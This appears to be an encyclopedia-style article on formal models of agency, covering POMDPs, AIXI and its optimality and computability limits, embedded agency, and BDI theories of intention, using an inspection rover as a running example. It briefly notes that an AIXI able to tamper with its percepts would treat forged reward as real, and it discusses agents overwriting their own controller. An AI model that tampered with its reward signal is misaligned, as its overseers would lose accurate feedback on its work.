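# Formal models of agency for embedded and autonomous planning systems

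## What a formal model of an agent is, and two meanings of "embedded"

In artificial intelligence and related theory, an agent is a system that people describe as perceiving its surroundings, choosing actions and pursuing goals. Robots, trading programs and human beings fit this description, and a thermostat loosely fits it too. A formal model of agency replaces the description with mathematics or logic. It specifies what kind of object an agent is (such as a function or a region inside a larger computation), what its inputs and outputs are, and what it would do in any given situation. Some models also specify what happens when the agent can change itself.

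No single definition of "agent" underlies this work. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that asking what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as asking what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. They instead describe a weak and a strong usage. In the weak usage, an agent is a computer system that runs without direct human intervention, exchanges messages with other agents, responds in time to changes around it and sometimes takes the initiative. The strong usage adds mental terms such as belief and intention.

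Researchers still disagree about whether some borderline systems are agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, reserves the word for systems that work out their course of action while they run, which excludes a robot on a preset trajectory. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, would include the same robot, because they define an agent as any physical entity that someone wants to view in terms of what it perceives and does.

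### A rover in two rooms, and the basic terms

A hypothetical inspection rover works in a building with two rooms. Exactly one room has a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and at the start each room is equally likely to be the faulty one. The rover can look at its current room, cross to the other room, or send a report that names one room and ends the job. Its camera returns "fault" or "clear" and is right 80% of the time in either room, with errors that are independent between looks. Looking and crossing drain a battery that the rover cannot recharge. The program that picks the rover's actions is a file on its own disk, the controller file, which the rover can also overwrite.

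An action, $a_t$, is what the agent does at step $t$. A percept, $e_t$, is one item of input: here, a camera reading together with the battery level. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives percepts from. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time,

$$h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t ,$$

and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every history, or a probability for each action, $\pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t)$. The words "for every history" matter. A policy covers strings of readings that the rover will never actually get, so it settles what the rover would have done as well as what it does.

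Definitions differ in details, such as whether the agent or the environment moves first, but they share the same core. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 2.1*, add the condition that a command may depend only on percepts that have already arrived. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same notation for agents built on language models, where the history is the record of the exchange between model and environment, and the policy corresponds to the model's parameters.

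A real agent rarely has its whole history to hand. It has what it has remembered, which Poole and Mackworth call its belief state. In probabilistic models a belief is more specific: a probability distribution over what may be true. Take a reading that points to room 1, meaning either "fault" in room 1 or "clear" in room 2. Such a reading has probability 0.8 if the fault is in room 1 and 0.2 if it is in room 2, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds on room 1 by four. If $d$ is the number of readings that point to room 1 minus the number that point to room 2, then

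$$P(\text{fault in room 1} \mid h_t) = \frac{4^d}{1 + 4^d} .$$

One reading raises the rover's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A second reading raises it to about 0.94 if it agrees with the first, or returns it to 0.5 if it disagrees. In logical models, a belief is a sentence that the agent accepts, such as "the fault is in room 1", with no number attached, so the modeller needs another rule for when the evidence is good enough to accept it. Either kind of belief can be an input to a world model, a representation that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions.

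A utility function represents the agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the histories or outcomes the agent prefers. For the rover, it might be 1 if the report names the faulty room and 0 otherwise. A reward is a number $r_t$ that arrives as part of the agent's percept and that the designer has built the agent to accumulate. For instance, the maintenance office might transmit a point after a correct report. Total reward, $r_1 + \dots + r_t$, is itself a utility function on histories.

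They differ in how they treat facts that never reach the agent. Russell and Subramanian define utility on the sequence of states that the environment passes through. They treat it as external to both agent and environment, because it defines the designer's problem and the agent need not contain a copy of it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, begin instead from a utility function on the history of interaction. If the maintenance office never replies, two runs of the rover can contain the same actions and readings even though the pipe leaks in different rooms. A utility function on states can score those runs differently, but one on histories must give them the same score.

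### Model, architecture and implementation

Wooldridge and Jennings sort research on agents by how far it has moved from specification towards a working system. Agent theorists specify the properties an agent should have. Architecture researchers study which software or hardware structures would give a system those properties, and how to divide the work among those structures. Research on programming languages for agents comes next in this ordering.

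Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function (in effect, the policy), the program that produces it, and the machine that runs the program. They call the machine the "architecture", but the word more commonly means the arrangement of an agent's modules and of the information that passes between them, which is the useful sense here. A module is a component with its own function and interface.

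The rover shows why the levels need separate names. Suppose its policy is to keep looking until $d$ reaches 2 or −2, or until the battery is nearly flat, and then report the likelier room. One program stores every reading and recounts them before each action. Another stores only the running value of $d$. A third is a lookup table with an entry for each possible string of readings (ten readings already allow 1,024 strings). All three implement the same policy. The architecture can vary too. Separate modules for vision, estimation and planning could produce this behaviour, and so could one trained network that maps camera pixels to motor commands. A model that specifies only the policy does not distinguish between these rovers.

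Conversely, many policies have no implementation on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian write $Feasible(M)$ for the set of agent functions that some program on machine $M$ can produce in time. The time limit is the hard part to meet. A chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end and return the right move, but it would run out of time first. A formal model can therefore specify an agent that nobody can build, as several well-known models do.

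In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein split an agent into two mathematical functions. Perception updates the agent's internal state, and action maps that state to outputs. They call the split entirely conceptual. A designer may or may not build the system out of modules that follow it, so a perception function in the model is not evidence of a perception module in the system.

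A list of components with a letter for each is not a formal model either. Foster characterises an agent as a tuple $(G, \Pi, M, E)$: a goal specification, a generator of policies, a memory and an interface to the environment. He says explicitly that this is a conceptual decomposition and that a rigorous model has yet to be developed. The tuple leaves open what kind of function $\Pi$ is, how to represent histories and what it takes to satisfy a goal. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) likewise defines an agent by five operations organised around a task (perception, state maintenance, reasoning and decision-making, action, and adaptation to feedback), whether symbolic rules, reinforcement learning or a language model carries them out. Both definitions help to distinguish agents from other software, but neither is enough to derive what the rover will do after two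 conflicting readings.

### Situated machines and embedded agents

"Embedded" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together because a physical robot satisfies both.

The older meaning of "embedded" comes from robotics. In 1990, Kaelbling and Rosenschein used "embedded agents" for computer systems that sense and act on their environments and track complex conditions as they change. Kaelbling's *Learning in Embedded Systems* gives mobile robots, factory process controllers and long-term software databases as examples. Under the heading *Embedded and Simulated Agents*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the word for a controller that runs in the real world rather than with a simulated body and surroundings.

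Roboticists also used "situated" to mean much the same thing. In a 2002 book quoted in Brown University's *Matsushita prototype robot vacuum*, Rodney Brooks defined a situated robot as one "embedded in the world", which responds to the here and now through its sensors and does not deal in abstract descriptions. In the earlier *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks distinguished being situated from having a body. An airline reservation system is situated because its answers change as its database changes, but it interacts with the world only through messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of the time had a body and had to correct for gravity, but it was not situated because it went through preset motions without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it. The usage continues in *Physical AI* (2026), which applies "situated" to agents whose behaviour takes place in an environment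 governed by spatial and physical relationships. "Situated" is the safer word for this older sense because "embedded" now has another meaning.

Calling a machine situated does little to determine how to model it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein represent the world as two interacting automata, one for the environment and one for the agent. Each has its own state and receives signals from the other, so the agent and its environment remain separate objects throughout. In their definition, an internal variable $x$ of the agent carries the information that $p$ if $p$ is true in every world state in which $x$ has its present value. Under this strict standard, no run of readings from the rover's camera would ever carry the information that the fault is in room 1, because the same readings could occur, however rarely, with the fault in room 2.

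The later sense denies that separation. Orseau and Ring gave an early formal version, in which the environment computes the agent and can also modify it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) popularized the term in AI safety research. It describes embedded agents by four entangled properties: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Demski and Garrabrant contrast these with "dualistic" agents, whose decision process lies outside the environment and is linked to it only by actions and percepts. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees and affects the game only through the screen and controller, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant think dualistic models leave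 out problems that any real agent faces.

"Situated" describes a machine's working conditions, while the later term, "embedded", describes where a model places the machine's decision process. The rover is situated regardless of how anyone models it. A dualistic model treats its controller as separate from the building. An embedded model includes the controller file among the things in the building that can change, along with the pipe and the battery. The rover, a technician or a voltage spike could alter that file.

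Each sense can apply without the other. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's robot Flakey was situated, since it drove around ordinary offices at the research institute SRI, but its designers modelled it as one of two automata. Orseau and Ring's example of an embedded agent is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and no roboticist would call that patch situated.

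The line between embedded and dualistic models is also not always sharp, because a dualistic model can sometimes correctly describe an embedded agent. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent an agent as an automaton that a larger computation simulates. They prove that if the rest of the world can influence the automaton's internal state only through its input, the automaton is equivalent to a policy interacting with a separate, partly hidden environment. The rover fails this condition if anything can write to its disk without going through the camera or the battery gauge.

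### Four questions and six views

Formal models also differ in how they represent perception, goals and self-modification, and in whether they specify any parts inside the agent or only the behaviour of the whole. Goals can be represented, for example, as rewards, as a utility function or as sentences to make true. Self-modification is an action by which the agent changes its own later policy, goals, beliefs or machinery. In Orseau and Ring's notation, for example, the policy outputs a pair at each step, consisting of an action $a_t$ and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ to use next.

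Six views of what an agent is give different answers:

- An agent is a policy facing a separate environment. The rover is a rule that turns histories of readings into moves.
- An agent is a holder of beliefs, goals and intentions, an intention being a goal or plan to which it has committed itself and which it keeps until a stated condition is met. The rover accepts that the fault is in room 1 and is committed to reporting it.
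- An agent is part of the world that it predicts, so its beliefs include a self-model, which concerns its own states, computation or future actions. A forecast of the building has the rover in it.
- An agent is a computation that its environment carries out. The rover's deciding is one more physical process in the building.
- Agency is an interpretation that an observer puts on a physical system. The rover is an agent if describing it as one accounts for what it does.
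- Agency is the joint work of modules. The rover is a camera process, an estimator, a planner and a motor controller that pass messages to one another.

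## The agent as a policy facing a separate environment

In the standard model of agency, the policy and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models them as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment amounts to a probability distribution $\mu(e_1 \dots e_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t)$ over percepts, given the actions so far.

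This model assumes very little about the environment, which can be random, have hidden variables, change its rules over time, and contain other agents. Hutter thinks that most, if not all, environments fit. Many planning methods need a stronger condition, the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) points out that every process has this property if its state is defined as its complete past. But such a state grows at every step and never recurs, so defining it this way makes calculation no easier.

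The model also defines the best policy exactly, as the one with the highest expected total reward for a given $\mu$, reward and number of steps. If there are finitely many actions, percepts and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so a best one exists. Researchers can therefore prove that a policy is optimal, or bound how far it falls short, before anyone builds the machine.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

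The rover's environment has a hidden variable, the location of the fault. The usual model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took from operations research and applied to planning in AI. It has six components:

- $S$ is a set of states of the world. For the rover, a state records the faulty room, the rover's own room, the charge left and whether the report has gone out.
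- $A$ is a set of actions: look, cross, report room 1, report room 2.
- $\Omega$ is a set of observations: here "fault" or "clear", together with the battery level.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Looking and crossing lower the charge, and no action moves the fault.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. After a look, the correct reading has probability 0.8.
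- $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The rover gets 1 for a correct report, 0 for a wrong one and $-c$ for each look, where $c$ is the worth of the charge that a look uses up. (The rover might need that charge in another building.)

The rover has no reason to cross, because a look is equally informative in either room.

Since the rover cannot see $s$, it keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each state. Suppose it takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Leaving the observation aside, the probability that it is now in $s'$ is $\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$. The probability of observing $o$ in that state is $O(s',a,o)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the overall probability of $o$:

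$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} .$$

Because the fault doesn't move, the sum leaves the odds on each room unchanged, and only the camera term matters. Each reading that indicates room 1 multiplies the odds on that room by four, as before, so the rover's probability for room 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.80 after one reading and to about 0.94 after a second.

The sum matters when actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end stops the robot. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three non-goal cells. After one move east without seeing the goal, its belief over the four cells is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move, it is 0.10,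 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure it is in the last cell, even though it made the same observation both times.

The belief is a sufficient summary of the history, which means that the rest of the history adds nothing useful once the belief is known. $T$, $O$ and $R$ depend on the past only through the present state, so the rover can evaluate any future plan using only the probabilities of the present states. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation, so older readings will not become relevant later either. For example, two readings for room 1 and one for room 2 leave the same belief about the fault as a single reading for room 1, so two rovers with these histories and the same charge should do the same thing from then on. The rover needs the full belief rather than just a best guess, because a rover that gives room 1 a probability of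 0.51 has much more reason to look again than one that gives it 0.99, even though both would guess room 1.

Beliefs can therefore take over the role of states, giving an ordinary, fully observable decision process in which the reward for action $a$ at belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model, so the reward the agent expects is also the true average. An incorrect model can make the agent overconfident. If a rover assumes its camera is right 80% of the time, two agreeing readings will lead it to a probability of 0.94, but if the camera is really right only 60% of the time, those readings justify only 0.69.

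### When another look is worth its battery cost

If the rover reports at even odds, its expected reward is 0.5. One look raises that to 0.8, so the first look is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 0.3.

A second look does not by itself raise the expected score. When the belief is 0.8, the next reading agrees with the first with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If it agrees, the belief rises to 0.94, and otherwise it falls back to 0.5. The expected score after the second look is $0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.80$, the same as before it. Reporting room 1 remains as good as any other report whatever the second reading is, so a rover that thinks only one look ahead would stop here.

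But it could also plan to look a third time if the second reading disagrees with the first. Its expected score is then $0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.8 = 0.896$, with an average of 1.32 further looks. The gain of 0.096 outweighs the expected penalty for battery use, $1.32c$, if $c$ is below about 0.073.

Repeating this calculation gives the whole optimal policy, provided the battery is large enough not to run out. If $c$ is above 0.3, the rover should guess without looking. Between 0.073 and 0.3, it should look once and report. Between about 0.023 and 0.073, it should keep looking until one room has two more readings in its favor than the other, and below that range it should wait for a larger lead. At $c = 0.05$, waiting for a lead of two takes 2.9 looks on average and earns a net reward of about 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a single look.

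The value of information depends on the plan that will use it, so the rover needs no separate objective for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it an advantage of POMDPs that they don't separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most actions do some of both.

### AIXI and the universal prior

To solve a POMDP, the planner needs what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does without one. It considers every computable environment at once and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the definition in one line. With $e_t$ standing for an observation and a reward together, it is

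$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[ r_t + \dots + r_m \big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) \,=\, e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Given $q$ and a string of actions, it outputs a string of percepts. The last sum includes only programs that output the percepts so far, followed by the particular future percepts under consideration.

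Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the chance that fair coin tosses would produce the program. A program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 as much weight. These weights make up the universal prior, which Hutter adapted from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

The bracket is the total reward from now until the last step, $m$. The alternation of $\max$ and $\sum$ to its left is called expectimax. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will have seen $e_t$ by the time it chooses $a_{t+1}$. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, waits for the percept, and repeats the calculation.

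AIXI learns by dropping from the sum every program that predicts a percept that does not arrive. This also works in noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, suppose the camera is 80% accurate. The first look in room 1 then returns "fault" in 80% by weight of the programs that put the fault there, and in 20% of those that put it in room 2. If the reading is "fault", the programs that predicted otherwise drop out and the odds become four to one in favor of room 1, just as in the POMDP. AIXI also needs no extra rule for exploration, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*. An action that reduces AIXI's uncertainty has a higher expected reward whenever the information would be useful later.

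### What the optimality proofs establish

The strongest results concern prediction. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit of a sequence is 0, and $\xi_t$ the probability that the universal prior gives it after the bits so far. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu) + \text{constant},$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. The total error over all time is finite, so the predictions must converge to the truth. Part of this carries over to agents that act. AIXI comes to predict the rewards of the policy that it actually follows, but it may stay wrong for ever about actions that it never tries.

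That gap makes it much harder to prove anything about how well AIXI acts. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the first action permanently fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 per step, and the action that earns 1 in one environment earns 0 in the other. No policy can do well in both, so no agent can approach the best achievable reward in every computable environment. Hutter did prove that if a single policy eventually achieves the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then so does a Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class. Suitable classes include repeated bets on slot machines with unknown odds, and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no mistake is permanent.

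Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI is still optimal for the class of all computable environments in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when the environments are weighted by the universal prior. This is correct, but it nearly restates the definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximises that average. Hutter calls this approach "optimal by construction" and compares it to the standard Bayesian solution for slot machines, which many people accept as optimal although it also depends on a chosen prior.

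How reassuring this is depends on the prior, which depends in turn on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program's length varies with the machine that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors in prediction, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can be disastrous for an agent that has to choose actions.

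Suppose the rover inspects a long series of buildings. One policy is to always report room 1 without looking, which earns half the points. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the rover follows this policy but gives no more points once it deviates. As long as the rover conforms, this environment predicts exactly the same percepts as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence counts against it and the rover never looks. The construction works for any computable policy, provided that the agent expects the policy to keep earning more than some small amount $\varepsilon$.

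Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has this property, including doing nothing, so it does not set AIXI apart. Their proof relies on the fact that for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival when they first choose different actions.

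Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that the Turing machine behind the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The machine can also be fairly close to the ordinary one, since with $\varepsilon$ at 1/1,000 it needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. BayesExp, another exploring agent, approaches optimal reward on average over time, whichever Turing machine defines its prior. However, Leike and Hutter note that it must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. This makes it poorly suited to a rover that can wreck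 itself.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

Computing the weights requires determining which programs produce a given string of percepts. No algorithm can do this in every case, because a program that has output nothing so far may be about to produce the string or may be stuck in a loop. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have already produced it. This total rises towards the true value, but the computer cannot determine how close it is.

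No computable method, however clever, can learn to predict every computable environment. For any computable rule that predicts the next bit, a short program can run the rule and output the opposite bit. That program is itself a computable environment, and the rule's predictions in it are always wrong.

A weaker requirement is limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must meet at least this standard to guide practical research. AIXI in its usual form does not, because exact ties in value between actions are hard to detect and because, with an infinite horizon, its definition of value assumes that the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version by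 accepting any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best and defining value one step at a time.

Some variants of AIXI are computable. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is limited to programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, and it needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ operations per step. For a length of 100 bits, $2^l$ is more than $10^{30}$. Another variant, MC-AIXI-CTW, handles a much narrower class of environments and samples possible futures instead of enumerating them. According to Hutter, it learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Planning can be hard even when the model is known, since planning in POMDPs over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general.

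### Perception, goals, self-modification and parts

In this model, perception consists only of conditioning on a percept, using Bayes' rule to reweight the states or programs. The goal is a number to maximise. In a POMDP the reward depends on the hidden state, whereas AIXI's reward is part of the percept, so an AIXI that could tamper with its percepts would treat forged reward the same as real reward. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Cole Wyeth regards the focus on reward as a product of its time and says that a broad class of utility functions would work instead.

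Although Kaelbling and colleagues draw the controller as a state estimator followed by a policy, the model does not specify what parts the agent must have. The rover example showed this with three interchangeable programs.

The model cannot represent self-modification. Even if a modeller added the contents of the rover's controller file to the state and let $T$ describe how overwriting changes them, the next action would still be $\pi(h_t)$, whatever the file contained. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the same point about AIXI, whose policy stays fixed because nothing in the environment can overwrite it. The rover model can only approximate self-modification by treating the new file as a motor fault, where the policy outputs "look" but the rover does something else.

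Defenders of AIXI concede most of this. Wyeth accepts that AIXI is dualistic and does not edit its own code, but replies that it specifies optimal intelligence, and an optimal agent has no need to improve itself. He adds that people got by for thousands of years as dualists about their own minds, and that the standard training of language models does not address the problem either. He expects a small change to be enough, perhaps like the AIXI variants that predict their own actions. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Wyeth, defend AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is not a method for building engines. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the model from general demands on behaviour, such as rationality and consistency over time, so its ingredients are less arbitrary than they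 may look.

This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as an upper limit, because how quickly any agent could learn from its percepts does not depend on where its program is stored. But the rover is far below that limit, so a better controller might well be worth installing. A technician could also overwrite even a perfect controller, whether or not the rover would benefit.

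## The agent as a holder of beliefs, goals and intentions

The POMDP rover never has to deliberate while operating, because its policy already gives an action for every sequence of readings, but for most tasks nobody can compute such a policy beforehand. Planning researchers began with the smaller problem of finding a sequence of actions that completes a given task. Intentions came into the model later, to explain how a machine should act when it has little time to think and the world changes while it thinks.

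### Classical planning

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts. An action $a$ has preconditions, $pre(a)$, which must hold before the agent can take it. Its effects are the facts that it adds, $add(a)$, and the facts that it deletes, $del(a)$. If $pre(a) \subseteq s$, then taking $a$ in state $s$ leads to

$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a) .$$

The goal is a formula, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state where the formula is true. The best-known early planner of this kind is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI in 1971. The robot Shakey used it, according to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017).

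Suppose the rover must now also attach a tag to the leaking pipe. The rover is in room 1, the leak is in room 2, and the door between them is open. Crossing to room 2 requires the rover to be in room 1 with the door open. It deletes "the rover is in room 1" and adds "the rover is in room 2". Tagging requires the rover to be in the room with the leak and adds "the pipe has a tag", which is the goal. A planner can work backwards from this goal. Tagging achieves it but requires the rover to be in room 2. Crossing puts the rover there, and its preconditions already hold. The plan is therefore to cross and then tag.

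The planner has no sensing, so someone has to supply the start state. If two readings have given the rover a probability of 0.94 that the fault is in room 2, the planner must treat that location as certain. It also assumes that the start state will not change before execution. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that planners of the time made this assumption. Some systems could monitor a plan and replace it if it failed, but their replanning modules also assumed that the world would not change while they ran. Finally, the goal is an input, so nothing in the planner accounts for why the rover should tag a pipe or when it should stop trying.

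Search can also take a long time. With four actions available at every step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions. Good planners avoid trying most of them, but they still need time, and somebody may lock the door while they search.

### Why a limited reasoner needs intentions

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, argued that intentions are useful because thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions. A real agent cannot work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility, as an ideal agent could, so it needs some way to limit the questions it considers.

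The plans an agent has already adopted can limit what it needs to deliberate about. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to attend a meeting. She thinks about how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes in her other planning that she will be there.

An agent's plans must be fairly stable, since a plan that she reconsiders every minute saves her no thought. They should also be partial. She can decide to buy a book while leaving open which route to take to the shop and which credit card to use, because she doesn't yet know enough to settle those details well. Each gap in the plan gives her a definite problem to solve later.

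Bratman and colleagues describe an architecture in which one process proposes ways to fill in the agent's existing plans and another proposes options in response to changes in the environment. All the options go through a filter, and the agent deliberates only about those that are compatible with its plans or that meet a condition for overriding the filter.

Suppose the rover intends to tag the pipe in room 2. Photographing a cracked window on the way is compatible with this intention, so the rover considers it. Sending the final report now would end the job, so the rover normally doesn't consider that. But its designer might add an override that makes the rover weigh reporting at once against carrying on when its battery is low.

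An override wastes time if the rover deliberates and then keeps its plan. Without an override, the rover saves that time but may miss a change it would have chosen after deliberating. The filter must require little computation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether two actions overlap in space and time, and they accept that such a filter will sometimes pass incompatible options or block compatible ones.

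This argument gives an ideal agent no reason to have intentions. The optimal POMDP policy contains no commitments, because the current belief determines the best action. AIXI does not need them either. Even the two-room rover could do without them, since its whole policy is easy to compute in advance. The case for intentions depends on how much computation deliberation takes and how quickly its results go out of date.

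### Persistent goals

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to specify exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Their central definition is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write as follows, leaving out here the letter that names the agent:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(\varphi) \equiv\ & \text{CHOOSE}(\text{LATER}\ \varphi) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg\varphi)\ \wedge \\
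& \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box\neg\varphi),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(\text{LATER}\ \varphi)\big) .
\end{aligned}$$

The agent has chosen that $\varphi$ should become true, and it believes that $\varphi$ is false now. It is committed to this choice, which means it cannot give the choice up before coming to believe either that $\varphi$ is true or that $\varphi$ will always be false.

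An intention is then a persistent goal to have done an action that one believed, just beforehand, one was about to do. Requiring this belief rules out accidents. If a technician shoves the rover through the door, the rover has crossed into room 2, but it hasn't carried out an intention to cross.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found several problems with this theory, which Creel and colleagues try to repair. One problem is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is currently false. Once the rover has intentionally looked, it believes it has just done that and cannot have it as a persistent goal. Yet the best policy in the last section often required several looks in succession. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action for the sake of an outcome, and the outcomes can differ.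 A lumberjack wants each stroke to make a deeper cut than the one before, and the rover looks a second time to get a second reading.

Singh also objected that persistent goals can come true without any effort by the agent. Suppose the rover has a persistent goal that the pipe be tagged, never concludes that this is impossible, and is always right when it believes that the pipe is tagged. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps such a goal forever, so the rover must eventually drop it. It can do so only if it believes that the pipe is tagged. That belief is true, so the pipe gets its tag even if the rover never moves. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent does not put off acting forever.

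Another difficulty is that the original definition requires an agent with several intentions at once to know in advance how to interleave all the steps. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which also requires a plan that the agent believes is about to succeed. This allows for the partial plans that Bratman wanted.

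### What the rover does at a locked door

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, hence the name BDI. In its logic, a possible world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches within a tree represent the choices open to the agent, while a set of different trees represents its uncertainty about the facts. The agent believes a formula if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Goals and intentions are defined in the same way, each with its own set of worlds.

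Each belief world has a corresponding goal world that keeps only some of its branches, and each goal world has a corresponding intention world that keeps only some of those. An agent that intends a result therefore also has it as a goal and believes it is possible.

The agent need not intend the side effects of what it intends. Rao and Georgeff's example is someone who wants a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but does not have pain as a goal. Likewise, the rover can intend to cross without intending to drain its battery. The logic allows this by including extra goal worlds that match no belief world, such as one in which crossing uses no charge. This gives the right answer, although it is odd for an agent's goals to include a world that the agent considers impossible.

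Commitment strategies govern how long intentions last. Let $\Diamond\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ is eventually true. A formula is "inevitable" if it holds on every future branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. Writing $I$ for $\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\ \Diamond\varphi)$, each strategy has an axiom of the form

$$I \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,(I\ \mathsf{U}\ X) ,$$

which means that the agent keeps the intention until $X$ holds, or forever if $X$ never does. The strategies differ only in $X$:

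- Under blind commitment, $X$ is $\text{BEL}(\varphi)$: the agent believes it has succeeded.
- Under single-minded commitment, $X$ is $\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\ \Diamond\varphi)$: the agent believes it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible.
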